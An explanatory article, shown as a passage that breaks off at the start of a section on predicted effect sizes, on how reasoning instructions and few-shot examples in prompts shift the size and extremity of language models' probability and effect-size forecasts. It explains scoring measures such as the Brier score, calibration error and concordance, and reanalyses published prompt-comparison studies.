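# How reasoning steps and few-shot examples in a prompt change the size of a language model's numerical forecasts

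## Background: asking a model for a number and scoring the answer

People increasingly use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to make forecasts. The model reads a description of a case and estimates how likely an event is, how large an effect will be or where a price will go. The text given to the model is called the prompt. Besides the question, many prompts include reasoning steps to follow, a few solved examples, or both. These additions can make the number larger, smaller or more extreme, whether or not they make it more accurate.

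Take a clinic that wants to know in advance what a reminder scheme will achieve. The plainest way to put the question to a model is this:

> A clinic sends a random half of its patients a text message the day before their appointment. By how many percentage points does the message raise attendance? Answer with a single number.

A plain request of this sort is a control prompt. The next version adds a stepwise framework, which is an instruction that tells the model which reasoning steps to take before it gives a number:

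> A clinic sends a random half of its patients a text message the day before their appointment. By how many percentage points does the message raise attendance? First list the main reasons patients miss appointments. Then estimate how many missed appointments a message could prevent. Finally, answer with a single number.

Another version drops the steps and adds calibration examples, solved cases that show the model how large typical outcomes are:

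> A letter about an unpaid fine raised payment by 2 percentage points. A phone call about flu vaccination raised uptake by 4 percentage points. A clinic sends a random half of its patients a text message the day before their appointment. By how many percentage points does the message raise attendance? Answer with a single number.

Suppose the model answers 5 to the control prompt, 11 with the framework and 3 with the examples (the trials and answers are fictitious). The clinic is the same in all three prompts, so at most one answer can be right.

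### The parts of a forecasting prompt

Every forecasting prompt needs a question and an answer format, and most also describe the case. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) used a nearly minimal control prompt, with one sentence requesting a probability between 0% and 100% in a fixed format, followed by the question. The study compared this control with 37 variants, most of which add a sentence or two. For instance, the step-by-step variant adds an instruction to work through the question in stages and explain the reasoning at each one.

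The prompt variants fall into four types. Framework prompts prescribe a method. Information prompts supply facts or tell the model to look for them, for example by starting from how often similar events happened in the past. Incentive prompts raise the stakes, say by telling the model that the user's career depends on the answer. Prompts for unguided reflection tell the model to think without telling it how.

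Solved examples count as "information" in this scheme, but they provide more than facts. The few-shot prompt in the same study (a prompt with a handful of examples) contains three questions about 2026 with the answers 65%, 40% and 55%, each followed by a few sentences of justification. These examples show the model what an answer looks like and what kind of argument accompanies it, but also three particular numbers, all fairly close to 50%. When the study came out in June 2025, none of the questions had an outcome yet, so the answers were themselves only forecasts. A calibration example in the strict sense includes a measured outcome, because its purpose is to show the model how large such outcomes really are.

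The requested number can be a probability, an effect size (the difference that some treatment makes), a rating on a fixed scale, or a quantity such as a price or a test score. Exaggeration looks different for each type. An exaggerated probability is too far from the neutral point of 50% and too close to 0% or 100%. An exaggerated effect size is too far from zero, and it has no upper limit. Ratings are limited by their scale, so a model that rates most things 6 out of 7 has little room to exaggerate upwards. Quantities have units, and a forecast in the wrong unit can be off by a factor of a thousand even if the reasoning behind it is sound.

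### How a model writes a number

A language model works with tokens, pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a digit. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe the process as a loop. The model takes in all the text so far and computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, which usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities:

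$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A procedure outside the network, the decoder, then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. The temperature, $T$, controls how far the choice spreads beyond the most likely token. In a toy example by Hydari and Iqbal with four candidate tokens and fixed scores, the most likely token has a probability of 0.87 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.64 at 1, and 0.45 at 2.

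A model usually needs several passes through this loop to write one number. In an example from *Decoding-based Regression* (2025), 1.23 can consist of the tokens 1, the decimal point, 2 and 3. A model that has written the digit 1 may therefore still be on its way to 1, 12 or 1,200, because the decimal point and the end of the number come later. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) trained separate small networks to predict a number's size from a model's internal state before the first digit appeared. The model was Llama-2-7B, a small, older open model that writes each digit as its own token, and its task was to continue series of numbers. The networks identified the order of magnitude of the coming number in more than 90% of cases. At least in this model and for this kind of task, the internal state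 therefore largely contains the number's size before the model writes it.

*RELISH* (2026) points out that choosing digits one at a time also ignores how close candidate numbers are to each other. For example, 39 and 41 are close in value but start with different digits, and token selection treats 3 as no closer to 4 than to 9.

A model generates written reasoning, also called "chain of thought", in the same loop before it gives its answer. Each token of the reasoning becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one. A sentence such as "forgetting explains half of all missed appointments" is therefore in the context when the model generates the number, much as if the user had typed it. Some models write reasoning without being told to. Schoenegger and colleagues included two of them in a second experiment, o1 and o1-mini, which OpenAI had trained to generate reasoning that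 users do not see. Hydari and Iqbal stress that hidden reasoning is also a sequence of generated tokens.

Repeated runs of one prompt differ mainly because the decoder usually draws tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities. One different word early in the reasoning changes the context for everything after it. Setting the temperature to zero makes the decoder take the most probable token every time, which removes the random draw but not all of the variation. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add many numbers affects the last digits of the sum. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this order depends on which other requests the hardware is processing in the same batch. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the difference is enough to change which one ranks first. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this numerical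 noise has little effect on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and the most effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8, a range that includes the leading digit of a forecast when two digits are about equally likely.

One answer per prompt is weak evidence that a framework or an example has moved a forecast. If the model's answers to the clinic question range from 4 to 9 under the control prompt, a single answer of 11 with the framework could easily be chance. Repeating the request shows how much the answers vary, and Piskorz and colleagues drew 100 answers for each series. Averaging over many questions also helps because the noise partly cancels out.

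### Scoring probabilities

The usual score for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities $p_i$ and the outcomes $o_i$, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and as 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A forecast of 80% costs 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. For events that happen with a frequency $q$, a constant forecast $p$ has an expected score of

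$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second term is the unpredictability of the events themselves, which no prompt can remove. Only the first term depends on the size of the forecast. If events of some kind happen 60% of the time, a forecast of 60% scores 0.24, one of 70% scores 0.25 and one of 90% scores 0.33. An instruction that pushes the model from 60% to 70% makes it sound better informed but worsens its score to 0.25, the same as always answering 50%.

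Expected calibration error isolates the question of whether the stated numbers match the frequencies. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, apply it to a model's confidence in its own answers. They sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, compare the mean confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers $n_b$ in it:

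$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

For forecasts of events, calibration error compares the model's stated probabilities with the share of events that happened, instead of the share of answers that were correct. Suppose a model gives 60% to ten events, of which six happen, and 90% to ten others, of which seven happen. The gaps are 0 and 0.2, so the average error is 0.1. If 40% of all events in a set happen and a model answers 40% every time, its calibration error is zero, but its forecasts are useless for telling one event from another.

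Sarfati and colleagues therefore also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer received a higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means perfect separation. The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all leaves it unchanged, though the calibration error may change a great deal.

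None of these scores shows directly whether a prompt has made forecasts bolder. For that there is the mean distance from 50%:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|p_i - 0.5|$$

In the first experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, with four models from 2024, this distance was 13.4 percentage points under the control prompt and 17.2 under the step-by-step prompt. The average forecast only fell from 45.3% to 43.5% because the forecasts spread out in both directions, so comparing averages would have missed the change. The formula doesn't include outcomes, so a larger distance can mean better or worse forecasts. The Brier score or the calibration error is needed to tell which.

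### Scoring magnitudes

Effect sizes and quantities call for other measures. The simplest is rank correlation, in the common version that bears the name of the psychologist Charles Spearman. It replaces each number with its rank and computes the ordinary correlation between the ranks:

$$\rho_s = r\bigl(\text{rank}(x),\,\text{rank}(y)\bigr)$$

A value of 1 means the predictions put the cases in exactly the right order, and 0 means the predicted order has no relation to the actual one.

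The concordance correlation coefficient is stricter, since it measures how closely the pairs of predicted and true values lie to the line on which the two are equal. Vallejos (2026), in *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables*, gives it as

$$\rho_c = \frac{2 s_{xy}}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (\bar{x}-\bar{y})^2}$$

where $s_{xy}$ is the covariance of the two sets of numbers, $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$ are their variances and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ their means. It is also the product of two factors, $\rho_c = \rho\, C_b$. Here $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation, and $C_b$ is a factor of at most 1 that shrinks when the means or the spreads differ:

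$$C_b = \frac{2}{v + 1/v + u^2}, \qquad v = \frac{s_x}{s_y}, \qquad u = \frac{\bar{x}-\bar{y}}{\sqrt{s_x s_y}}$$

A poor concordance can come from a weak relation, a wrong scale or both, and a reader cannot tell which from that number alone.

The effect size ratio deals with size alone. Mühlenbernd (2026), in *Social Meaning in Large Language Models*, introduced it to compare model ratings with human ones, together with a summary over $n$ effects, the calibration deviation score:

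$$\text{ratio}_i = \frac{|\text{predicted effect}_i|}{|\text{measured effect}_i|}, \qquad \text{deviation score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\text{ratio}_i - 1|$$

A ratio of 1 is a perfect match, and a ratio of 3 means the model predicted three times the measured effect. A deviation score of 0 means every predicted effect had the right size.

### Ordering and scale

Suppose three treatments have true effects of 1, 2 and 4, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8. The predictions are in the right order, but their scale, or overall size, is twice what it should be. Another model predicts 2, 1 and 4. Its average is correct, but it has swapped the two smaller effects.

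| Predictions for true effects of 1, 2, 4 | Rank correlation | Effect size ratios | Deviation score | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 8 | 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 2, 1, 4 | 0.5 | 2, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 2, 4, 8, each halved | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

The model with the swapped effects scores better on both concordance and deviation score. But halving every prediction would remove all the error from the model that predicted 2, 4 and 8, while multiplying the predictions can't correct a wrong order. Picking the strongest of several treatments requires only the right order, but deciding whether an effect justifies its cost also requires the right scale. A prompt can improve the order and worsen the scale, or the reverse, so a single combined score can hide what the prompt did.

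The concordance of 0.47 comes from dividing the sums in the variances and the covariance by the number of cases, here 3. Vallejos divides by one less than the number of cases, which gives 0.55 for the same predictions. The two versions hardly differ with hundreds of cases, but a study with only a few should state which one it uses.

The deviation score also has weaknesses. A model that predicts an effect of zero every time gets a ratio of 0 and a score of 1, the same score as a model that doubles every effect. Understatement can't raise the score above 1, but exaggeration can raise it without limit. Very small measured effects can also dominate the average. For example, a prediction of 0.5 for a measured effect of 0.1 contributes a deviation of 4, although it is off by only 0.4. And because the formula takes absolute values, a prediction of the right size counts as perfect even if its direction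 is wrong. The score is most informative when reported with the separate ratios and the number of directions the model got right.

The scale of a model's forecasts is easy to misread, as a study of models from late 2026 shows. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) collected 288 proposed changes to machine-learning programs, ran them, and had five models predict the test score after each change. They expressed predicted and actual changes in standard deviations of the actual changes on the same task, then fitted a straight line to the predicted changes as a function of the actual ones. $R^2$, the share of variance the line explains, measures how well a model tells good ideas from bad ones, and they use the slope to measure size. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an $R^2$ of 0.49 and a slope of 0.61, and the weakest, Kimi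 K3, had 0.13 and 0.21. The models predicted direction better than size, and Opus 5.5 got the sign right for 82% of the changes and Kimi K3 for 69%. All five slopes were below 1, so Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates the size of large changes.

That is true of the changes that turned out large, but it doesn't mean the predictions were too small in general. A forecaster who can only partly tell which ideas will have a big effect does best to keep each prediction fairly close to the average change. The slope is then below 1 even if the actual changes among ideas with the same prediction average exactly that prediction. Fitting the line the other way round, with actual change as a function of predicted change, gives a slope equal to $R^2$ divided by the original slope. Each additional standard deviation of predicted change went with only about 0.8 standard deviations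 of actual change for Opus 5.5 and 0.6 for Kimi K3. By this measure, which starts from what a user has before the experiment, the predictions were somewhat too extreme, and scaling them up would probably have increased the squared error. The effect size ratio also starts from the measured effect, so the same caution applies to it wherever a model can only partly tell large effects from small ones.

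### Three possible causes of a shift

The clinic's answers of 5, 11 and 3 differ in scale. The scores above can reflect such a difference, but they don't show which of three possible causes produced it.

The instruction itself may change the forecast, even if the model writes nothing before its number. For example, a request to list reasons why patients miss appointments may suggest that a reminder could prevent many of them. The text the model writes in response to the instruction may also change the forecast. Once the model has written four plausible reasons and a generous estimate for each, a large total follows naturally. The third possible cause is the values in the examples. Figures of 2 and 4 percentage points may teach the model that reminders have small effects, which is useful if the trials are typical, or they may pull its answer towards those figures without teaching it anything.

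Ordinary comparisons between prompts don't separate these causes. An example with worked reasoning adds both its values and a style of argument, and either could change the forecast. A stepwise framework usually adds both an instruction and more text. Some models write out their reasoning even under the control prompt, so a framework changes what they write more than whether they reason in writing.

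Reasoning written before a number isn't necessarily the source of that number. When Sarfati and colleagues made a forecasting model answer before it had reasoned, it usually gave the same answer as it later did with reasoning.

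## Stepwise instructions and probability forecasts

In June 2025, Schoenegger and colleagues published a comparison of 38 prompts. Several instructions moved the forecasts far from 50%. Some of these bolder forecasts were more accurate than those under the control prompt, and others were less accurate.

### The test

The team ran each prompt on four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic, GPT-4o from OpenAI and Llama 3.1 405B from Meta. The 100 yes-or-no questions came from *ForecastBench*, a benchmark by Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) that includes only questions whose answers are unknown when the forecasts are due. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, such as whether the company X would declare bankruptcy in 2024. Others follow a template, such as whether the average temperature at Clermont-Ferrand airport in France would be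 higher on 15 December 2024 than a week earlier. All 100 questions resolved in December 2024, months after the models' training data ended.

The prompts contained the question and the instructions, but no news. The temperature was zero and an answer could have at most 2,000 tokens. Each variant adds to or rewrites the one-sentence control prompt. These are the cores of eight of them:

| Prompt | Instruction |
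|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Work through the question in steps, "explaining your reasoning at each stage" |
| Bayesian reasoning | Begin with a prior "based on historical data or general knowledge" and revise it with every further fact |
| Propose-evaluate-select | "Generate 5 candidate answers" with reasons, weigh their strengths and weaknesses, and pick the most promising |
| Fermi estimation | Break the question into parts, "estimate each component using your general knowledge" and combine the estimates |
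| Base rate first | "what is the historical frequency of similar events?", then adjust for the case at hand |
| Frequency | "Out of 100 similar cases, in how many would the event occur?" |
| Few-shot | Three other questions, each with a forecast and reasons |
| Anti-anchoring | "Ensure that your prediction is not influenced by initial values or assumptions" |

The few-shot examples concern India's role in global growth, lab-grown meat in American grocery chains and the language of the year's most watched streaming series. Every example answer gives the number first, as in "I'd give this a 65% chance", and then the reasons. A model that copies this pattern states its forecast before it writes any reasoning, whereas chain-of-thought prompting puts the reasoning first.

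### How far the forecasts moved

In the control, forecasts were on average 13.4 percentage points away from 50%. Bayesian reasoning increased this distance by about half, to 19.9 points. Propose-evaluate-select increased it to 17.5, Fermi estimation and chain of thought each to 17.2, and the few-shot prompt to 15.4. The anti-anchoring prompt reduced it to 11.9.

Longer reasoning doesn't always make forecasts more extreme. In two variants, the models wrote either a debate or a dialogue between someone who expects the event and someone who doesn't, and the distance was only 13.9 points in both. Arguing both sides may keep the forecast near the middle, while step-by-step reasoning tends to end up favoring one.

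Instructions about confidence had modest effects. With a warning against overconfidence, the distance was 13.7 points, no lower than with the control prompt. Another prompt promised a tip that ranged from $100 for a perfect forecast of 0% or 100% down to nothing for a forecast of 50%. This rewards extreme answers, and the distance rose to 16.0 points.

Simple copying of the example values doesn't seem to explain the few-shot result. The mean forecast rose slightly, from 45.3% to 47.2%, towards the three examples' average of 53%. But the examples are all within 15 points of 50%, so copying them should have pulled the forecasts towards the middle, and instead they spread out.

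### When a bolder forecast scores better

The expected Brier score for an event with true probability $q$ is $q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$, so a prompt lowers (improves) it only by moving the forecast $p$ closer to $q$. With $q = 0.4$, a forecast of 50% has an expected score of 0.25, 40% scores 0.24, 30% scores 0.25, and 20% scores 0.28. An instruction that moves the model from 50% to 30% therefore leaves the expected score unchanged, and one that moves it to 20% worsens it, even though the event is more likely not to happen. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) defines as one that gives the best expected score to the perfect probabilistic forecast.

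Bold forecasts are especially harmful on questions close to a coin flip, such as the Clermont-Ferrand temperature question. If the true probability is 50%, moving the forecast 20 points in either direction worsens the expected Brier score by 0.04. A model can always generate reasons why next week should be warmer, but they won't improve the forecast enough to offset that penalty.

For a whole set of forecasts, a little algebra separates the cost of boldness from its return:

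$$\text{Brier} = 0.25 + S - G$$

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - 0.5)^2, \qquad G = \frac{2}{N}\sum_i (p_i - 0.5)(o_i - 0.5)$$

$S$ is the cost of leaving 50%, and it grows whichever way the forecast moves. $G$ is the return, and it grows when forecasts above 50% go with events that happened and forecasts below 50% with events that didn't. The means and standard deviations that Schoenegger and colleagues published are enough to calculate $S$, and the change in the Brier score then gives the change in $G$. The split is approximate, because the models refused slightly different questions under different prompts. All changes are relative to the control prompt:

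| Prompt | Mean forecast | Mean distance from 50% | Change in cost $S$ | Change in return $G$ | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 45.3% | 13.4 points | – | – | – |
| Bayesian reasoning | 47.6% | 19.9 points | +0.027 | +0.002 | +0.025 |
| Propose-evaluate-select | 47.0% | 17.5 points | +0.015 | −0.013 | +0.028 |
| Chain of thought | 43.5% | 17.2 points | +0.017 | +0.033 | −0.016 |
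| Fermi estimation | 45.6% | 17.2 points | +0.014 | +0.010 | +0.004 |
| Base rate first | 42.8% | 15.9 points | +0.012 | +0.028 | −0.016 |
| Few-shot | 47.2% | 15.4 points | +0.002 | −0.001 | +0.003 |
| Frequency | 42.7% | 15.2 points | +0.010 | +0.029 | −0.019 |
| Anti-anchoring | 44.1% | 11.9 points | −0.003 | +0.002 | −0.005 |

Chain of thought and Fermi estimation moved the forecasts equally far from 50%, with similar penalties for doing so. The gain from agreement with the outcomes was about twice the penalty under chain of thought and slightly less than the penalty under Fermi estimation. Bayesian reasoning had the largest penalty and almost no gain. Propose-evaluate-select made forecasts bolder than the control prompt did, but its gain was smaller because the forecasts agreed less with the outcomes.

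### Lower forecasts on questions that mostly resolve No

A better Brier score doesn't necessarily mean that a prompt helped the models tell likely events from unlikely ones. If most of the events didn't happen, lowering every forecast a little will also improve the score. The chain-of-thought, base-rate-first and frequency prompts all lowered the mean forecast to about 43%, while the Bayesian-reasoning, propose-evaluate-select and few-shot prompts raised it to about 47%. Across all 37 variants, the correlation between the mean forecast and the change in Brier score is 0.66, or 0.65 without the two worst prompts. The correlation between distance from 50% and the change in Brier score is only 0.36, and it disappears without those two prompts.

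In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) tested Google's PaLM 2, whose training data ended in July 2022, on 78 questions from a prediction market among Google employees. A basic prompt scored 0.122 (lower is better), compared with 0.156 for a base-rate strategy and 0.190 for breaking the event into sub-events. When they told the model to write a rationale before its answer, its probabilities rose. This usually made the forecasts worse, because the basic prompt's mean forecast was already 25% and the scores they give for each outcome imply that only about a quarter of the events happened.

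Pratt and colleagues therefore also calculated a weighted score, which gave events that happened the same total weight as events that didn't. On this measure the basic prompt scored 0.196 and the breakdown strategy 0.205, so most of the gap between them disappeared. The base-rate strategy still did clearly worse, at 0.254. Pratt and colleagues also reworded each question to ask about the opposite outcome. The model's average probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to only 86%, so it tended to give low numbers whichever way the question was worded.

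### Why some frameworks may have backfired

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without the probabilistic reasoning behind it. This could produce extreme forecasts if the models counted the same evidence more than once. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by a factor for each piece of evidence. With a prior of 40%, or odds of 2 to 3, three arguments that each double the odds raise them to 16 to 3, or 84%. If the three arguments restate one fact, the odds should double only once, to 4 to 3, or 57%. Such overlap was likely in the experiment, because the prompt contained no evidence beyond the question and the models had to take both the prior and the updates from the same stored knowledge. This explanation is only a hypothesis, and testing it would require checking how often the written updates reuse a fact.

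The problem with propose-evaluate-select may be its selection step. Suppose a model's five candidates are 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 80%. Picking one at random gives an expected Brier score 0.045 worse than averaging them, because the variance of the candidates adds to the error. The evaluation step has to identify the better candidates well enough to make up for that. A related variant, in which the models wrote three answers and chose the most consistent one, scored 0.005 worse than the control prompt, a difference that chance could easily explain.

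The Fermi estimation prompt and a similar prompt that splits the forecast into key events also require the model to combine several estimates. The mean forecast under each prompt was slightly above the control's 45.3%, although multiplying the probabilities of necessary steps should lower a forecast. The models either combined the estimates in some other way or started from higher ones.

### How firm the differences are

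Schoenegger and colleagues preregistered their main analysis. They took each forecast's Brier score and subtracted the score of the same model's control forecast on the same question. A mixed-effects regression then estimated the average difference for each prompt, with a separate offset for each question and each model. In this analysis, only two prompts differed reliably from the control, and both gave worse forecasts. Brier scores were higher by 0.030 with Bayesian reasoning and by 0.033 with propose-evaluate-select.

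The published estimates, however, appear to compare each variant with the average of all the variants rather than with the control. The 37 estimates add up to almost exactly zero, as they would under that comparison. The average of the variants was about 0.005 better than the control, which would explain why each estimate is about 0.005 higher than the plain average difference from the control that the study reports in a second, simpler analysis. The table above therefore uses the plain average differences. Bayesian reasoning and propose-evaluate-select remain the worst prompts, but their harm relative to the control is slightly smaller than the published estimates.

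The study also seems to have corrected for multiple comparisons twice. With 37 tests, one or two will fall below the usual 5% threshold by chance, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure adjusts the p-values to limit the share of such false positives. The frequency prompt has a z-ratio of −2.56, or a p-value of about 0.01. The study lists its unadjusted p-value as 0.128, which is exactly the result of one round of correction, and its adjusted p-value as 0.774. The second round doesn't change which prompts pass the threshold, but it makes the promising ones look much weaker than they were.

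The simpler analysis used a t-test for each prompt, also registered in advance. After correction, three prompts beat the control: frequency, base rate first and step-back, which has the model state a general principle before it answers. Chain of thought narrowly missed significance, with an adjusted p-value of 0.086. These tests are too lenient, since they treat about 390 differences per prompt as independent, although the differences come from only 100 questions. If the four models' differences on the same question have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error should be 1.4 times as large, and the frequency prompt's t-statistic falls from 3.3 to 2.4. Every comparison also uses the same single set of control forecasts, so if the control happened to do badly in that run, all 37 variants look better than they are.

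An experiment of this size can only detect fairly large effects. The typical standard error is about 0.006 even with the lenient assumption, so a single test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.017. A strict correction for 37 tests raises the detectable difference to about 0.024. For comparison, the best and worst of the four models were only 0.019 apart. The lack of reliable improvements therefore doesn't show that the prompts had no effect, and the prompts that came out ahead probably did so partly by luck.

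The answer limit of 2,000 tokens is short by current standards and may have kept the reasoning brief. It doesn't seem to have cut off answers under the longer frameworks, since propose-evaluate-select, which requires five candidates with reasons and an evaluation, produced as many usable forecasts as the simplest variants.

### Compound prompts and reasoning models

The second experiment used the same 100 questions and added OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, with a limit of 4,000 tokens. Schoenegger and colleagues combined prompts that had done well, used tools from OpenAI and Anthropic to generate others, and adapted several from earlier research. None of these 18 prompts was reliably better than the control after correction.

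The results for combined prompts show how uncertain the first results were. Base rate first and chain of thought had each improved the score by 0.016 on their own, but together they improved it by only 0.007, which could easily be chance. Combining the frequency prompt with chain of thought improved it by about 0.016, no more than the frequency prompt alone. Combining base rate first with the frequency prompt lowered the mean forecast to 38.4%, below the mean for either prompt in the first experiment, and was about as accurate as the average compound prompt.

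The highest mean forecast, 50%, came from a prompt that experienced human forecasters had written for ForecastBench. The prompt has the model turn the question into a statement and give the odds that it is true. The model then thinks of two or three related statements, gives new odds for the original assuming each one is true, and settles on overall odds. In the main analysis, this odds-ratio prompt was 0.023 worse, the experiment's only significant result. This estimate also seems to be relative to the average variant. Compared with the control, the prompt was 0.016 worse, with a p-value of 0.036 before correction and 0.124 after.

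The forecasts may be high because the prompt never asks for the probability of a related event. Suppose the model gives an event a 30% chance, which would rise to 70% if some unlikely related event happened. The 30% already accounts for that possibility, so the forecast should stay at 30%. The model needs the related event's probability to weight the 70% correctly, and if it just averages the two numbers, it will forecast 50%.

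Schoenegger and colleagues found largely the same effects with reasoning models. But the published estimates combine all six models, so they don't show whether instructions matter less for a model that already reasons before every answer.

Karger and colleagues found mixed results with models of the same generation. They compared a direct request for a number with a "scratchpad" prompt, which outlines a reasoning procedure. Both prompts included the current market forecast or another reference value. On the full set of 1,000 questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.123 with the scratchpad and 0.143 without it (lower is better). GPT-4 Turbo also did better with the scratchpad on this set, which included many questions about pairs of events, but it did better without the scratchpad on a subset of 200 single-event questions.

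### Searching for better prompts automatically

People wrote the 38 prompts, so better ones may exist that nobody had thought of. In June 2025 Wilson, an engineer at the forecasting platform Metaculus, reported on a program that searches for better prompts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed 25 prompts, and the program tested them on 112 questions. Gemini then altered and combined the five best to produce the next 25, and this continued until the program had tried 100. The best few were then tested on a separate set of 230 questions. The search started from a stepwise prompt rather than a control prompt in the sense used here. The starting prompt has the model write down the time left, the outcome if nothing changes and a scenario for each answer, and it includes the statement that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome".

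The questions were still open, so Wilson scored each forecast $p$ against the Metaculus community's forecast $c$ as if that were the true probability:

$$100\,\bigl[c\,(\log_2 p + 1) + (1-c)(\log_2(1-p) + 1)\bigr]$$

Higher is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0. Repeating the community forecast throughout would have scored 38.8. The table gives the results on the test questions with 90% confidence intervals:

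| Model | Starting prompt | Best prompt from the search | Second-best prompt from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.4 ± 8.0 | 0.4 ± 7.1 | 11.7 ± 4.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 ± 6.3 | 21.5 ± 4.0 | 19.7 ± 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3 ± 3.9 | 16.3 ± 6.6 | 18.1 ± 3.5 |

The search prompts were ranked on the 112 search questions, and for two of the three models the ranking reversed on the test questions. The search clearly helped the small GPT-4.1-nano, probably helped GPT-4.1, and didn't help DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The prompts found for GPT-4.1 improved the scores of GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini, both from OpenAI, but worsened those of Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. A good forecasting prompt may therefore be partly specific to one developer's models, although Wilson calls this finding tentative. In a quick look at the results, prompts with "Bayesian" in their name seemed to do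 worse than the starting prompt.

Part of the gain may come from making the forecasts less extreme. This score penalizes overconfidence even more than the Brier score does. If the community forecast is 20%, a forecast of 10% scores 21, but one of 2% scores −15, far worse than always answering 50%. Any wording that keeps a weak model away from the extremes can therefore raise a negative score a lot, even if it adds no information about the events.

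In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Self-Improve*, Kacholia (2025) had nine models revise their own prompts. After every five or ten questions, a model received the outcomes and its scores, wrote a critique and updated the prompt. On 49 test questions, none of the nine forecast significantly better with the final prompt than with the first. GPT-4o-mini became significantly worse. After updates every five questions, its mean forecast had risen from 58% to 67% and its Brier score had worsened by 0.061. About 53% of the test events happened, so raising every forecast by nine points would have worsened the score by only about 0.017. The rest must have come from changes that differed between questions.

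Kacholia also found that some models were much more sensitive to prompt wording than others. Every revised prompt significantly changed GPT-4o-mini's score, compared with about one in ten or fewer for the reasoning model o3-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score, in reasoning mode, changed significantly with only one of 18 revisions in one set-up but with seven of nine in the other, so reasoning models can also be sensitive to wording.

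### Models of 2026

*AI Forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus's May 2026 overview, concludes from a prompt search and a follow-up that the choice of a frontier model matters most. But in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, the five best bots with scaffolding, meaning extra machinery around the model, beat their plain baseline by 5 to 11 points per question. That gain equals about nine months of progress in the models themselves. Scaffolding can include searches, several forecasting steps and the averaging of answers, so the gain is not evidence for any particular instruction. *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best?*, which draws on a spring 2026 survey of bot makers, advises them to work on research features more than on reasoning features, based on correlations among 48 bots.

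Wording can still matter on its own. When *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) replaced its standard prompt, which includes a base-rate step, with a simpler 2024 template that ForecastBench also uses, the score fell from 70.6 to 65.3 (higher is better). The model had no search or other tools with either prompt. The prompts differ in many ways, so the base-rate step may not be the reason. For forecasts of effect sizes rather than probabilities, Vivalt's *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) found no systematic gain from reference-class or scenario prompts on models up to GPT-6 Astra.

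Bayesian structure has also done better than it did in 2025. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes AuditForecast, a system in which the model sets a base probability and then multiplies the odds by a factor for each piece of evidence. On 90 questions from the prediction market Polymarket that resolved in May 2026, GPT-5.4 had lower Brier scores with this system than with a plainer routine of thinking and searching. The advantage held at low, medium and high reasoning effort and was largest at low effort, where the plainer routine did much worse.

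This contradicts the 2025 result less directly than it seems to. GPT-5.4 is a much stronger model than those of 2024, and it could search the web, so it could update on facts that weren't already part of the base probability. The 2024 models had only the question and their memory. The structure also changed how GPT-5.4 searched. At medium and high effort, AuditForecast ran far fewer searches than the plainer routine, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the improvement came from the Bayesian steps and how much from better-targeted evidence.

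## Theory-based reasoning steps and predicted effect sizes

When a language model predicts the result of an experiment, it often gets the direction of the effects right and ranks the treatments well but overestimates the size of the effects. The best-known evidence is *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, Nature, 2026), which covers 70 preregistered survey experiments with nationally representative American samples, 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered the survey questions in the role of many different Americans. Some of these simulated respondents saw the treatment, such as a persuasive message, and others didn't. The predicted effect was the difference between the two groups' average answers.

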